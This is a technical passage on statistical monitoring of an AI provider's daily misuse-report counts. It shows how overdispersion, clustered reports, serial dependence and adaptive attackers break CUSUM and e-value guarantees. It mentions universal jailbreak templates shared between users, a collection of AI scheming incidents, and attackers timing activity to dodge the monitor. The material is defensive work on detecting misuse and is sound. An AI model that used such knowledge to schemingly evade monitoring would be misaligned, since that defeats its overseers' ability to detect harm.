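The negative binomial model instead lets the underlying rate vary from day to day. *Evidence synthesis for count distributions based on heterogeneous and incomplete aggregated data* (2013) describes it as a Poisson count whose rate follows a gamma distribution. If the rate has mean μ and variance φμ², the count has variance μ + φμ². With μ = 20 and φ = 0.05, the count's variance is 40, double the Poisson variance of 20, even though the rate's standard deviation is only 22% of its mean.

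Clusters of reports can produce the same negative binomial distribution as a varying rate. The variance is also 40 when about 14 clusters arrive a day, with an average size of 1.4 reports and 72% of clusters containing a single report. The provider cannot tell from daily totals whether the cause is clusters or a varying rate, but it needs to know because merging related reports corrects only for clusters.

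### What clustering does to the Poisson factor

The Poisson factor for a rise from 20 to 30 is e^(−10) · 1.5^x, and its expected value has to be at most 1 while nothing has changed. Write the variance of a negative binomial count as 20 · (1 + κ), so that κ = 0 is the Poisson case. The expected factor is then

E[L] = e^(−10) · (1 − κ/2)^(−20/κ), for κ between 0 and 2.

With a variance of 40, κ is 1 and the expected factor is e^(−10) · 2^20, or about 48. With a variance of 60 or more, the expected factor is infinite. At a variance of 60, when the daily count is already high, each additional report makes the count about two thirds as probable and multiplies the score by 1.5. These effects cancel, so the terms of the sum that gives the expected factor stop shrinking.

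The table gives the consequences for CUSUM with a threshold of 1,000. The last three run lengths come from a rough numerical solution.

| Variance of the daily count | Variation in the daily rate | Expected factor | Average run length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 (Poisson) | none | 1 | about 5,200 days |
| 30 | 16% | 4.5 | about 400 days |
| 40 | 22% | 48 | about 130 days |
| 60 | 32% | infinite | about 45 days |

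A variance of 30 is enough to push CUSUM's false alarms above the provider's limit of one in 1,000 days. The Shiryaev–Roberts sum does no better, because it never reaches the threshold later than CUSUM.

An analyst watching the score would see little wrong. The logarithm of the factor is 0.405x − 10, which is linear in x, so its average depends only on the mean count and is −1.89 a day in every row of the table. With a variance of 40, the score rises on 23% of days, compared with 16% under the Poisson model. It stays near zero most of the time, as it should, until a day with very many reports pushes it over the threshold.

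Fitting the baseline more carefully does not help either. *Robust Universal Inference For Misspecified Models* (2023) fits a Poisson model to negative binomial data and finds that the closest fit, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, has the correct mean however large the variance is. A provider that fits a Poisson model to last year's reports therefore gets the right baseline of 20, but the fitted model does not reveal the extra variance.

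Other methods built on the Poisson model fail in the same way. The fixed threshold of 36 reports a day gives a false alarm about once in 1,240 days on Poisson counts, but once in 67 days at a variance of 40. Weiß simulated a control chart that tracks an exponentially weighted moving average, which gives recent counts the most weight. The chart gave a false alarm after about 370 Poisson counts on average, but after only 93 to 95 negative binomial counts with the same mean and a variance two thirds higher. In *Bayesian Superiority in On/Off analysis* (2026), tests that physicists use to find a signal above background noise also gave more false positives on overdispersed data. The increase began at κ = 0.1, which in the running example is a variance of 22.

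Larger clusters inflate the score more. If the 20 reports expected each day come in clusters of five, with four clusters a day on average, the expected Poisson factor is about 13 million. A single day with nine or more clusters, or at least 45 reports, takes the score past 1,000. This happens on 2.1% of days, so the average run length cannot exceed 47 days.

### How clustered misuse reports are

The most direct evidence comes from the scheming incidents that Shaffer Shane and colleagues collected. Even after they merged duplicates, the daily counts had 1.8 times the variance that a Poisson model allows. At a mean of 20, the same ratio would give a variance of 36 and an expected Poisson factor of about 16. Merging obvious duplicates may therefore not be enough, although scheming by AI systems is different from misuse by people, and a provider's own flags may behave differently.

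Threat reports from providers show why accounts can be a poor unit of analysis. In OpenAI's Cambodian scam case, any flags on the banned accounts would have stemmed from one organisation's activity. This single case shows that such networks exist, but not what share of reports they produce on an ordinary day.

Reports from unconnected people can cluster when those people use the same prompt. Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025), in *JAILBREAKSOVERTIME*, collected 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless requests from February to December 2023. They focused on universal jailbreaks, which are templates into which a user can insert any harmful request. People discover these templates, share them online and then use them at scale. Because the copies share most of their text, a classifier is likely to flag nearly all of them or hardly any.

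The dates in that dataset cannot show how large the clusters are. For part of the dataset, Piet and colleagues sampled prompts for each day from archived pages of JailbreakChat, a website where users voted on jailbreaks, with probabilities proportional to the prompts' net votes. How often a prompt appears there on a given day therefore depends on its net votes and the sampling, not on how often people used it against a model.

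News coverage is only an analogy for misuse reports. Abraham and colleagues counted 5,300 reports of 1,200 incidents in the AI Incident Database in October 2025, or 4.4 reports per incident. Self-driving cars had 7.5 reports per incident and deepfakes had 3.8. For deepfakes, the researchers used a negative binomial regression with φ set to 1.5, which would imply a variance of 620 at a mean of 20. These figures depend heavily on what journalists find interesting. From 2019 to early 2025, the monthly numbers of self-driving incidents in the database and of collisions that companies had to report to California had a correlation of only 0.12.

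The provider has to choose what to count and then measure the variance in its own stream of reports, because none of this gives it a value to use in its model.

### Counting causes instead of reports

The provider can group the reports that share a cause and count each group once. Suppose four clusters of five reports arrive on an average day, and misuse then rises to six clusters a day. The factor for a day with k clusters is e^(−2) · 1.5^k. If the clusters are independent Poisson events, the expected factor before the rise is 1, and the guarantee holds again.

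After the rise, the logarithm of this score grows by 6 · log(1.5) − 2, or about 0.43, a day. The delay is then 6.9/0.43, or about 16 days, even though the average still rises from 20 reports a day to 30. The provider's original calculation gave 3.2 days because it treated five reports with one cause as five separate pieces of evidence. A better statistical method would not shorten the delay much, because if the size of the clusters never changes, all the information about the rise is in their number, and the classical lower limit on the delay applies to that number.

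The unit also determines what counts as a rise. If there are still four clusters a day but their average size grows from 5 to 7.5 reports, the total again reaches 30 while the cluster count stays the same. This could happen when a new jailbreak lets existing abusers do more, and the provider would want to know about it. The provider can run one e-detector on clusters and another on reports and average the two, as long as the second uses a factor that allows for clustering.

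Accounts are the easiest unit to count. Grouping reports by account combines one user's repeated attempts, but it misses the connection between accounts run by the same gang. Grouping by prompt connects people who copied the same jailbreak, but it counts a hundred separate users as one event. This may be right for a monitor that looks for new jailbreaks, since the users share one discovery, but it is wrong for a monitor of total harm.

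Grouping related reports takes time, which can bias the comparison with the baseline. An investigator may discover in March that twelve accounts flagged in January belonged to one person. If the provider calculates its baseline from the corrected January records but counts today's accounts as they arrive, today's count is too high relative to the baseline and the score drifts upwards. The simplest remedy is to use the groups known at midnight each day, both in the baseline period and now, and to leave later discoveries out of the score.

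### A limit on each account

Keeping only the first report from each account discards information about how active the account is. The provider can instead count up to m reports from each account per day, where m is fixed.

A limit on reports per account helps most when a few accounts produce very large bursts. Suppose 16 unrelated reports arrive on an average day, and about every ten days one account adds 40 more. The mean is still 20, but the variance is 176. The Poisson score passes 1,000 on almost every day with a burst, so the monitor raises an alarm about every ten days. With a limit of two, the burst adds only 2 to the count and the mean falls to 16.2, which becomes the new baseline.

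The limit also yields a factor with a guarantee. Suppose the number of accounts flagged each day is a Poisson count, the accounts act independently, and none contributes more than m reports. If the limited count has a mean of 20, the provider can use the m-th root of the ordinary Poisson factor:

L(x) = [e^(−10) · 1.5^x]^(1/m).

To show that this is fair or unfavourable, let S be one account's contribution, which lies between 0 and m. An exponential curve lies below the straight line joining any two of its points in the interval between them, so 1.5^(S/m) is at most 1 + 0.5 · S/m. Averaging over the compound Poisson model then gives an expected value of at most 1, however the contributions vary between 0 and m.

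Taking the root also divides the growth of the logarithm by m. With m = 2, a rise from 20 to 30 takes about 6.4 days to detect. With m = 5 it takes 16 days, the same as for clusters of exactly five. The provider therefore has a reason to set the limit low. But with m = 2, an account with 500 flagged requests counts the same as one with two, so the provider needs a separate rule for such accounts. The guarantee also fails if the accounts are not independent, as when many users copy one prompt on the same day.

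### Modelling the extra variance

If the provider cannot identify the clusters, it can replace the Poisson likelihood with a negative binomial one. Take a baseline variance of 40 and suppose that every day's rate rises by half. The likelihood ratio is

L(x) = 0.8^20 · 1.2^x.

Each report now multiplies the score by 1.2 instead of 1.5, and each day divides it by about 87 instead of 22,000. At 30 reports a day, the logarithm of the score grows by 1.01 a day, which gives a delay of 6.9 days.

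Public-health monitors already use negative binomial models for disease counts. *Early warning CUSUM plans for surveillance of negative binomial daily disease counts* (2010) combines a negative binomial CUSUM with a regression that forecasts each day's background count, because overdispersion and a changing background hamper conventional charts. The documentation for an R disease-surveillance package on R-universe also recommends the negative binomial distribution when overdispersion is likely.

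This method needs a reliable figure for the variance, because a chart that allows for some overdispersion can still fail when the counts are more overdispersed than assumed. *Stein EWMA Control Charts for Count Processes* (2024) tested moving-average charts designed for negative binomial counts with a variance 5/3 times the mean. When the true ratio was 5/2, the average run length fell from 370 to 135 for counts with a mean of 2, and to 125 for those with a mean of 5.

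A month of data gives only a rough estimate of the variance. If the true variance is 40, an estimate from 30 independent days has a standard error of about 11, so the provider could easily get 30 or 50. A wrong estimate does less harm than before, though. If the provider assumes 40 and the true variance is 60, the expected factor is 1.9 instead of infinity. The provider can assume 60 to be safe, which keeps the expected factor below 1 when the true variance is 40 but raises the delay from 6.9 to 10.5 days.

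### A factor that assumes only a mean

The provider may not want to assume any distribution at all. Suppose it knows only that the count cannot be negative and that its mean, given the history, is at most 20. It can then use

L(x) = 1 + c · (x − 20), with c between 0 and 1/20.

The expected value of x − 20 is at most zero, so the expected factor is at most 1. The upper limit on c keeps the factor from going negative on a day without reports. In the earlier example of a count that is 0 or 40 with equal probability, this factor averages exactly 1 instead of 250. Reports can arrive in clusters of any size, as long as the expected daily count is at most 20.

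*Hypothesis testing with e-values* presents the same bet as a check on forecasts of financial risk. If a bank forecasts that a nonnegative loss X will average at most r, and the forecast is correct, then X/r has an expected value of at most 1. A bettor who stakes a fraction λ of their money on this ratio and keeps the rest multiplies their money by (1 − λ) + λX/r, which is the formula above with r = 20 and c = λ/20. The forecast r can change every day, so the provider can use a baseline that follows traffic. The observations may also depend on each other, provided each day's forecast is correct given the past.

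The score grows slowly because it has to remain valid under extreme distributions. In one such distribution, a day has N reports with probability 20/N and none otherwise, where N is at least 20, so the mean is 20. A valid factor's value at N reports, multiplied by 20/N, can be at most 1, so the factor cannot exceed N/20. A day with 100 reports can therefore multiply the score by at most 5, whereas the Poisson factor would multiply it by about 18 trillion.

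A curved formula does not get around this. Larsson, Ramdas and Ruf (2025), in *Testing hypotheses generated by constraints*, determine every valid factor for null hypotheses defined by limits on averages. For a nonnegative count with mean at most 20, their theorem implies that every valid factor lies on or below a straight line of the form given above. They also show that if the data could take any value, positive or negative, no valid factor could exceed 1, so the bet would be useless. The bet works on reports because a daily count cannot be negative. *On the optimality of coin-betting for mean estimation* (2024) proves a similar result for whole sequences of observations with fixed lower and upper limits, so combining several days in some other way does not get around this either.

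With c = 1/20, a day with 30 reports multiplies the score by 1.5, and a day without reports reduces it to zero. Setting c to 0.049 avoids the zero, and the score grows almost as fast. After a rise to 30 reports a day, the logarithm of the score grows by about 0.38 a day on Poisson counts, and the delay is about 18 days. The provider faces this delay even if its reports were never clustered. For a rise to 25 reports a day, the delay is about 35 days, compared with 12 for a Poisson factor set to the right rate.

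### Adding a limit on the variance

Between a full distribution and a bare mean, the provider can assume a mean and an upper limit on the variance. Larsson and colleagues also work out this case. For an observation y with mean zero and standard deviation at most σ, every factor that no other valid factor improves on has the form

1 + α · y + β · (y²/σ² − 1), where σ²α² + (2β − 1)² ≤ 1.

For the running example, y is x − 20 and σ² is 40. The choice β = 0.4, with α as large as the condition allows, turns the expression into a square:

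L(x) = [0.775 + 0.1 · (x − 20)]².

Under the null hypothesis, where the variance is 40, this factor has an expected value of 0.6 + 0.01 × 40 = 1. A count of thirty reports multiplies the score by about 3.1, twice as much as the factor that assumes only a mean. On negative binomial counts whose variance is 40 before the rise, detection takes about 8 days, compared with 6.9 for the negative binomial likelihood. The provider therefore loses only about a day by not assuming a particular distribution. If the true variance is 60, the factor's expected value is 1.2, which is closer to 1 than the likelihood method's 1.9.

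Because of the square, unusually low counts also raise the score. A day with no reports multiplies it by 1.5, since a count that low is surprising when the mean is 20 and the variance is at most 40. The score can therefore reach the threshold because a broken classifier has stopped flagging anything, so the provider should look at the counts before it searches for a new jailbreak.

The table compares detection delays, calculated with the classical formula, after the average rises from 20 to 30 reports a day. In the first stream, the baseline variance and the variance limit are both 40, and every day's rate rises by half. In the second, the number of five-report clusters rises from four to six a day, and the variance limit is 100.

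| What the score assumes | Negative binomial stream | Clusters of five |
|---|---|---|
| Poisson reports (guarantee fails) | 3.2 days | 3.2 days |
| Negative binomial with known variance | 6.9 days | – |
| Poisson clusters that the provider can identify | – | 16 days |
| Mean and a limit on the variance | 8 days | 18 days |
| Mean only | 19 days | 23 days |

For the clustered stream, the score that uses only a mean and a variance limit detects a rise almost as fast as counting clusters does, without requiring the provider to identify them. A provider that knows little about who is behind its reports may therefore do better to measure the variance carefully than to build an elaborate system for merging accounts. It still needs to know that 100 is a safe upper limit on the variance given everything it has seen, and one unusually large campaign can exceed a limit that held for years.

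## Reports that lead to more reports

Many bursts of reports last longer than a day. People who learn about a new jailbreak pass it on, and others try it the next day. A newspaper story brings in complaints for a week. A gang keeps working through its accounts until the provider closes them, and the investigators who close them find older cases in the logs. In each case, one day's count helps predict the next day's, which statisticians call serial dependence. It can violate the only condition required for the monitor's guarantee, which is that the expected factor is at most 1 given the history.

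### Self-exciting processes

The usual model for events that trigger further events is the Hawkes process, or self-exciting process. *Nearly second-order asymptotic optimality of sequential change-point detection with one-sample updates* (2017) describes it as a Poisson process whose rate depends on past events. If earlier reports arrived at times t_1, t_2 and so on, the rate at time t is

λ(t) = μ + α · Σ φ(t − t_i).

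Here μ is the rate of reports that no earlier report triggered, and α is the average number of further reports that each report triggers directly. The function φ, which integrates to 1, describes how these follow-ups spread out over time. According to *Detecting weak changes in dynamic events over networks* (2016), the process settles into a stable pattern if α is between 0 and 1. Its long-run mean rate is then μ/(1 − α). If α is greater than 1, each report triggers more than one other on average, and the stream keeps growing.

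With μ = 10 a day and α = 0.5, the stream averages 20 reports a day, half of them follow-ups. Suppose that the delay between a report and a follow-up it triggers is exponentially distributed with a mean of one day. Twenty extra reports just before midnight then raise the next day's expected count from 20 to about 28, and they lead to 20 further reports in total, on average. The Poisson factor for a rise from 20 to 30 has an expected value of at least 50 on that next day, although the long-run mean is still 20 reports a day.

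This model fits a jailbreak that spreads from user to user. It fits a news story less well, because the complaints all come from the story, not from earlier complaints. The provider may not be able to tell from daily counts which of the two happened, but the damage to the guarantee is the same either way.

### A stable stream that sets off the alarm

Suppose the stream alternates between quiet spells averaging 15 reports a day and busy spells averaging 40. Quiet spells last 20 days on average and busy ones last five. The stream is therefore quiet 80% of the time, and its long-run mean is 0.8 × 15 + 0.2 × 40 = 20 reports a day. Within a spell, the daily counts are independent and Poisson. This pattern has gone on for years and does not change.

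The detector that bets on a rise from 20 to 30 nevertheless raises an alarm about two days into a busy spell. It raises an alarm when the logarithm of its score reaches 6.9, and each busy day adds an average of 6.2. The alarm comes on the first busy day about 40% of the time. If the spell lasts at least two days, the chance of an alarm by the second day is about 94%. A provider that was willing to accept one alarm in 1,000 days would get about 115 if it reset the score after each alarm.

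After a busy day there is an 80% chance of another, so the conditional mean is 0.8 × 40 + 0.2 × 15 = 35, and the expected factor is about 18,000. After a quiet day the conditional mean is only about 16, but the expected factor is still about 1,100 because there is a 5% chance that a busy spell begins. A factor that assumes only a mean of 20 works after quiet days but fails after busy days, when its expected value is about 1.7 because the mean is above 20. A detector that uses this factor and adds up the scores raises an alarm after about eight busy days in a row. Roughly one busy spell in five lasts that long, so an alarm occurs about every four months.

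Serial dependence also makes the baseline much harder to estimate. A 30-day average has a standard error of about 4.6 reports in this stream, compared with 0.82 for independent Poisson counts. The provider would need about three years of data to estimate the long-run mean as precisely as 30 independent days would.

### Whether these alarms are false

Every alarm is false if the null hypothesis is that the long-run mean is 20, because that hypothesis is true throughout. If the null hypothesis is instead that the conditional mean is at most 20 every morning, the alarms are correct, since it is false after each busy day. *Gaussian-efficient testing by betting on the mean of bounded data* (2026) formally states a null hypothesis about the conditional mean for observations between 0 and 1, under which each observation has the same expected value given everything before it.

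Test martingales suit conditional hypotheses, because each bet has to be fair when the bettor places it. Testing a long-run mean requires a further assumption. A stream could average 40 reports a day for a year and 15 a day for the next four, and still have a long-run mean of 20. No finite record can rule this out, so the provider has to assume a limit on how long busy spells last or how slowly the dependence fades.

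The provider can also define the whole alternating pattern as normal. Shin and colleagues allow this because their null hypothesis can be any set of distributions over entire streams. Every bet must then account for whether the stream has recently been busy.

The right choice depends on what the provider will do after an alarm. If busy spells are campaigns that investigators can cut short, an alarm on the second day is useful even if a campaign comes every month. If they are waves of complaints after news stories, the same alarm wastes the investigators' time. A team that hunts for campaigns should test the conditional mean, while a team that wants to know whether misuse is higher than last year needs a null hypothesis that includes ordinary busy spells.

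### Alarms on forecasting data

Two experiments show how badly a monitor can fail when its data are dependent. They used forecasts of physical measurements, not abuse reports, so a provider cannot infer its own alarm rate from theirs. The mechanisms behind these failures could also occur in misuse monitoring.

Han and Qu (2026), in *When the Martingale Never Stops Firing*, ran three pretrained forecasting models on five public data streams covering transformer temperatures, weather, electricity use and road traffic. At every time step, a model forecast the next 96 values, and an adapter, a small program that learns from recent errors, corrected the forecasts. A conformal test martingale monitored the size of the errors and raised an alarm at a score of 20, which corresponds to a 5% false-alarm probability on exchangeable data. Han and Qu tested three versions of the system, each in 45 runs.

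All 135 runs raised alarms, between 18 and 1,340 each. If the scores had been exchangeable, no more than about 7 runs should have raised any. The median first alarm came at step 460. Han and Qu call these runs clean because they had not corrupted the data, but real weather and traffic change, so some alarms may have been justified.

Han and Qu's controls rule out a simple programming error. When they fed the same monitor independent artificial scores, at most 1 run in 60 raised an alarm. When they ran the complete system on artificial data whose underlying pattern did not drift, all 60 runs raised an alarm. They recommend such a null-calibration control for every deployed monitor.

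E-detectors did no better. Han and Qu replayed the recorded data through CUSUM and Shiryaev–Roberts versions with thresholds of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000, and each raised an alarm in all 135 runs. At a threshold of 10,000, the Shiryaev–Roberts version produced a median of 320 alarms per run, compared with the 1.3 to 5.2 expected if nothing had changed. Both versions worked correctly on independent data.

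### Why the alarms kept coming

*The Premise Is the Problem* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up, separates the causes. One is that the monitor uses the same data many times. The system makes a new 96-step forecast at every step, so two consecutive forecasts share 95 of the 96 true values used to score them. Each score is the sum of 96 squared errors. If the forecasts are otherwise correct, consecutive scores share 95 of those errors, and the correlation between scores k steps apart is (96 − k)/96. One large error raises 96 scores in a row, and the monitor counts each as new evidence.

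To isolate this effect, Han and colleagues generated artificial data with a known correct forecast and changed only whether consecutive scores shared errors. The table shows the result alongside the results for the main controls.

| Data | Runs that reached the alarm threshold |
|---|---|
| Real streams, complete system | 135 of 135 |
| Independent artificial scores | at most 1 of 60 |
| Artificial data without drift, complete system | 60 of 60 |
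| Artificial data, separate errors for each score | 2 or 3 of 60 |
| Artificial data, overlapping errors | 58 or 59 of 60 |
| Real streams, forecasting models without the adapter | 45 of 45 |

The same mistake would occur if a misuse monitor bet every day on the total number of reports from the past seven days. Each report would appear in seven totals and multiply the score by 1.5 seven times, or by about 17. The score would be roughly the seventh power of the correct one, so it would reach 1,000 when the correct score was about 2.7. Ville's inequality would then allow a false-alarm probability of up to 37% instead of 0.1%.

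The adapter caused a different problem in the artificial data without drift. As its estimate of the noise settled, the average score rose from 90.2 to 96.1. Each new score therefore tended to rank above the earlier ones, which looks like a change. With the noise estimate fixed, only 1 to 3 runs in 60 raised an alarm. A provider could see something similar while tuning a new classifier.

Fixing the noise estimate did not help on the real streams, where all 45 runs still raised alarms. The forecasting models' errors were dependent, because a model that forecasts too low at noon usually forecasts too low at one o'clock as well. Even without the adapter, these errors pushed the score past the threshold in all 45 runs, or in 39 when the researchers scaled the errors by their recent size. Scoring only one of the 96 forecast steps at a time, which removes the direct overlap, still left between 21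 and 90 crossings in 90 runs, depending on the step.

Raising the threshold did not help either. Han and colleagues replayed 90 recorded runs with the threshold raised from 20 to one million, and all 90 still crossed it. When the data are dependent, the score can keep growing for as long as the dependence favours the bettor, so there may be no threshold high enough to be safe.

### When the response makes the errors worse

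In these experiments, an alarm also changed the adapter, which was a Kalman filter, a standard method for updating estimates as data arrive. To help it adapt to real changes, the filter quadrupled its uncertainty estimate after an alarm, allowed for ten times as much change in the data, and altered how quickly it discounted older data.

On the weather data, this response made the forecasts much worse. Forecast errors rose for a while before one extreme event, and the monitor raised an alarm every 5 to 10 steps, which kept the adapter unusually sensitive. With one forecasting model, the error at the event was 12 times that of the same adapter without a monitor. With the other two models, errors grew so large that the researchers' safeguard stopped all six runs, even though nobody had corrupted the data.

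Most of the damage came from the sudden increase in uncertainty. Han and colleagues ran the system 450 times with different data and types of corruption, and the safeguard stopped 60 runs. When they removed only the increase in uncertainty from the response, it stopped one. These runs gave the adapter all 96 true values at once, which is impossible in a real deployment because most of those values aren't known yet. With realistic delays and the full response, the safeguard stopped only two of 450 runs, but the final errors on the weather data were still higher than without a monitor.

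The full response did not help with real changes either. Han and Qu found that, in artificial data with known changes, the monitored system adapted more slowly than the unmonitored one and ended with roughly four times the error. Limiting the influence of unusually large errors was more useful, although that method has no anytime-valid guarantee.

A provider can create a similar loop if it responds to an alarm by lowering the classifier's threshold. The classifier then flags more harmless sessions, the monitor raises another alarm, and the loop continues if the provider lowers the threshold again. The provider can avoid this by resetting the baseline after each change, or by continuing to run the original classifier and monitoring only its flags.

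### Predicting the next count

The most direct fix is to include the dependence in the null hypothesis. Each morning the provider calculates the probability of every possible count for that day, given recent counts and the pattern it regards as normal. The betting factor then compares these probabilities with those for a raised pattern. If the model of normal behaviour is correct, the expected factor is 1 every day, and the original guarantees hold.

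As with clustered counts, using the correct mean does not make a Poisson factor valid. After a quiet day the mean is 16.25, but a Poisson factor with that baseline and a bet on a 50% rise has an expected value of about 7,000. The provider has to use the full mixture, a 95% chance of a Poisson count with mean 15 and a 5% chance of one with mean 40. In practice it also has to infer from past counts whether yesterday was quiet or busy.

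Suppose both rates then rise by half, to 22.5 and 60, which raises the long-run mean to 30. By a rough calculation, detection takes about five days if the rise begins in a quiet spell and just under two if it begins in a busy one. A provider that trusts only its forecast of the mean can use the factor that assumes only a mean, with the forecast in place of 20. This is valid if the forecast is never too low, but detection takes nearly four weeks.

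In the self-exciting stream, correctly predicting follow-up reports can slow detection. Suppose the rate of untriggered reports rises from 10 to 15 a day, which raises the total from 20 to 30. The null model accounts for the additional follow-ups, so its predicted rate is 10 + 0.5 × 30 = 25 reports a day. The monitor has to distinguish 30 from 25 instead of 30 from 20, and the delay grows from about three days to about two weeks. The dependence causes this longer delay, because a follow-up report is weaker evidence of a new problem than an unrelated one.

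*Sequential change-point detection for mutually exciting point processes over networks* (2021) builds a CUSUM for Hawkes processes by recalculating the expected rate from past events. The paper proves a lower bound on the average run length. The detection delay is expected to follow the classical formula, but the paper leaves the full proof to future work.

All these methods need a good model of how reports depend on each other in normal periods, which is hard to estimate. A year gives the provider only about 15 busy spells from which to learn how long they last. *Sequential Change Detection under Markov Setup with Unknown Pre-change and Post-change Distributions* (2025) proposes a modified CUSUM for data with a simple form of dependence when the distributions before and after the change are both unknown. This method still needs enough normal data and the right form of dependence.

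A provider that distrusts any such model can set its baseline at the busiest normal level. With a baseline of 40 and a bet on 60, the expected factor is at most 1 in any mixture of quiet and busy days. The test can then detect the same 50% rise only during busy spells, so detection takes about a month, and it would miss a rise confined to quiet days. This rule is about as fast as betting on the predicted mean, and the provider needs to know only that a normal day's count is Poisson with a rate no higher than 40.

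### Spacing observations apart

Observations far enough apart are often roughly independent. *The noise level in linear regression with dependent data* (2023) traces this idea to Bernstein in 1927. In the alternating stream, the provider could bet on only every tenth day. Ten days after a busy day, the chance of another busy day is 24.5%, close to the long-run 20%. The provider can therefore treat each count it bets on as a nearly independent draw from the 80–20 mixture.

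The guarantee is still only approximate. After a busy observation, the expected factor of a bet against this mixture is about 1.04. If the provider knew how much dependence remained, it could correct for this by making the bet slightly less favourable. A month-long campaign would break the assumption completely.

Spacing out the observations also delays detection. One observation every ten days gives only 100 observations in 1,000 days, so a threshold of 100 is enough for the required run length. Even with this lower threshold, detecting the 50% rise takes about four weeks.

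Han and colleagues tested spacing on their forecasting data by keeping one score in 96, so that no two of the kept scores shared a true value. They prove that this restores the guarantee when the correct forecast is known and the errors are independent. On recorded real streams, 3–4% of the spaced sequences crossed the threshold, compared with 63–67% of sequences with the same number of consecutive scores. But these sequences came from the same runs, so the percentages do not establish a false-alarm rate.

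The improvement was less impressive when the spaced monitor ran live. Only 10 or 11 of 45 runs raised an alarm, depending on how quickly the true values became available. But this was mainly because the monitor checked 96 times less often, and alarms per score fell by only 42% and 17% in the two cases. Without the adapter, spaced errors still crossed the threshold in 26 of 45 runs. A gap that removes shared data does not necessarily remove dependence already in the stream.

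### Averaging interleaved scores

With a spacing of ten days, the provider ignores nine days out of ten. It could instead average ten scores, one run on days 1, 11 and 21, another on days 2, 12 and 22, and so on. So far, averages of e-processes have been safe only when all the bets were fair given the same history.

Here the daily counts are not independent. On day 1 the provider places a bet on day 11, and the counts on days 2 to 10 give some indication of whether it will win. Someone who stops monitoring when those counts suggest a loss and continues when they suggest a win can raise the expected score above 1.

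Choe and Ramdas (2024), in *Combining Evidence Across Filtrations*, demonstrate this effect with a conformal test martingale. They generated independent yes/no observations with a 30% chance of "yes" and stopped each run after five consecutive "no" results. The average score over 10,000 runs was 1.39, even though the 30% chance never changed. The score is safe when the decision to stop depends only on the ranks it uses, but here the decision depended on the observations themselves.

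They discuss several repairs for h interleaved scores:

- The provider can decide to stop and then wait another h − 1 steps before reading the average, so that every open bet has finished. With ten scores this takes nine days, and the average may fall in the meantime.
- It can average the highest value that each score has reached and divide by e · log h, which is about 6.3 for ten scores. This gives a valid alarm rule, although the result is not an e-process. In the running example it adds about 11 days to the delay.
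- It can apply an adjuster, a function that reduces each score's highest value enough to make the average an e-process. One adjuster turns m into (m − 1 − log m)/(log m)², so a score of 1,000 counts as about 21. To reach an adjusted value of 1,000, a score has to grow to about 141,000, which takes roughly four more weeks.

In a proof about independent data, Ramdas takes another approach and counts each score as zero except on the days when its own bet finishes, so nobody can gain by stopping in the middle of a bet. The same argument works for dependent data if each bet is fair when the provider places it. Only one of the ten scores counts on any day, so that score has to grow ten times as large, which takes about two weeks longer.

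All of these methods still rely on the assumption behind spacing, that the bet on day 11 is fair given everything known on day 1. Averaging makes the result less dependent on which days the provider chose, but each score still gains evidence only once every ten days.

### Working with blocks

Block methods keep several consecutive days together and leave a gap before the next block. The β-mixing coefficient measures the dependence that remains across the gap. *Estimating β-mixing coefficients* (2011) defines β(a) as the total variation distance between the joint distribution of two parts of the stream, separated by a time a, and the distribution they would have if they were independent. Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to the same event.

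If the provider treats m separated blocks as independent, the error in any probability is at most (m − 1) · β(a). *Split Conformal Prediction and Non-Exchangeable Data* (2022) uses this technique to reduce a problem with dependent data to one with independent data, plus a penalty. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Time Series Forecasting* (2025) derives similar guarantees. Both papers assume that the data are stationary.

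For the alternating stream, β(a) is at most 0.32 · 0.75^a. The table gives the penalty when the provider uses five-day blocks for 1,000 days.

| Gap between blocks | Number of blocks | Possible increase in false-alarm probability |
|---|---|---|
| 10 days | 67 | more than 100%, so the bound is useless |
| 20 days | 40 | 4 percentage points |
| 30 days | 29 | 0.16 percentage points |

With the longest gap, the provider discards six days out of every seven, and a rise can go unobserved for a month before the next block begins. The penalty also grows with every additional block, so a monitor that runs forever has no guarantee unless the provider keeps lengthening the gaps.

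Blocks are more useful for estimating a threshold from past data. A provider might shuffle last year's daily counts many times and measure how often its monitor raises an alarm. Shuffling single days would break up the busy spells and make false alarms seem much rarer than they are. *Nonparametric Change-Point Detection for Modern Data* (2026) warns that shuffling single observations destroys serial correlation that the null hypothesis allows, and mentions a method that moves whole blocks instead.

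The blocks have to be long compared with a busy spell, and the provider has to know that it needs them. *DOMIC* (2026) includes a test for choosing between single observations and blocks. For stationary data that need blocks, the probability that the test selects them approaches 1 as the record grows, if the dependence appears in one of five statistics within a chosen number of time steps. The test can miss dependence over longer periods, such as that caused by a campaign that returns every few months.

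### When the baseline learns the rise

A rolling 30-day baseline can miss slow growth in misuse, and one that adapts fast enough to follow busy spells can also miss a sudden rise. Suppose the provider moves its baseline a quarter of the way towards each day's count and always bets on a rise of 50% above it. If reports then jump from 20 a day to exactly 30 and stay there, the baseline is 20 on the first day, 22.5 on the second and 24.4 on the third. A score that starts on the first day reaches about 22 on the second and then falls, never coming near 1,000, because the baseline keeps rising towards the new level.

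Han and colleagues found the same problem when they added a lasting change to their forecasting data. The adapter adjusted to the change within 96 steps. An e-detector with a threshold of 400 found the change within 960 steps in 28 of 45 runs when it used the original forecasting model's errors, but in none when it used the adapted model's errors. The detector raised no alarm over the same period in the 45 matching runs without the change.

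A provider can therefore keep a fixed model of normal behaviour, including busy spells, alongside the adaptive one. The adaptive model can detect sudden departures from recent behaviour, and the fixed model can detect a rise that lasts. If the fixed model omits some of the dependence between reports, the guarantee on its average run length no longer holds. Han and colleagues acknowledge that dependence leaves the same guarantee unjustified for their own e-detector. The provider can reduce the risk that a real rise becomes part of the baseline by updating the fixed model only after investigators have examined a period and found no new misuse. This requires investigators to examine periods without alarms too.

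## Attackers who react to the monitor

Attackers notice when accounts disappear, and some adapt. They may choose when to act, keep their activity small, reword requests or file false reports. These reactions raise three separate questions: whether false alarms stay as rare as the test guarantees, how much misuse occurs before an alarm, and whether the number of reports still follows the amount of misuse.

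### An attacker who picks the day

The false-alarm guarantee holds whatever day the attacker picks, as long as the expected factor given the history is at most 1 until the attack begins. The average run length is defined for a stream with no attack, so Shin and colleagues can let the attacker study all past reports before choosing when to begin and what to do.

An attacker can lengthen the delay by timing the attack, but not by much. In the running example, the Shiryaev–Roberts sum is usually below 1. An attack that starts when the sum is 0 instead of 1 gains a factor of 2, which the score recovers in about eight hours at 30 reports a day. Few attackers could see the score anyway.

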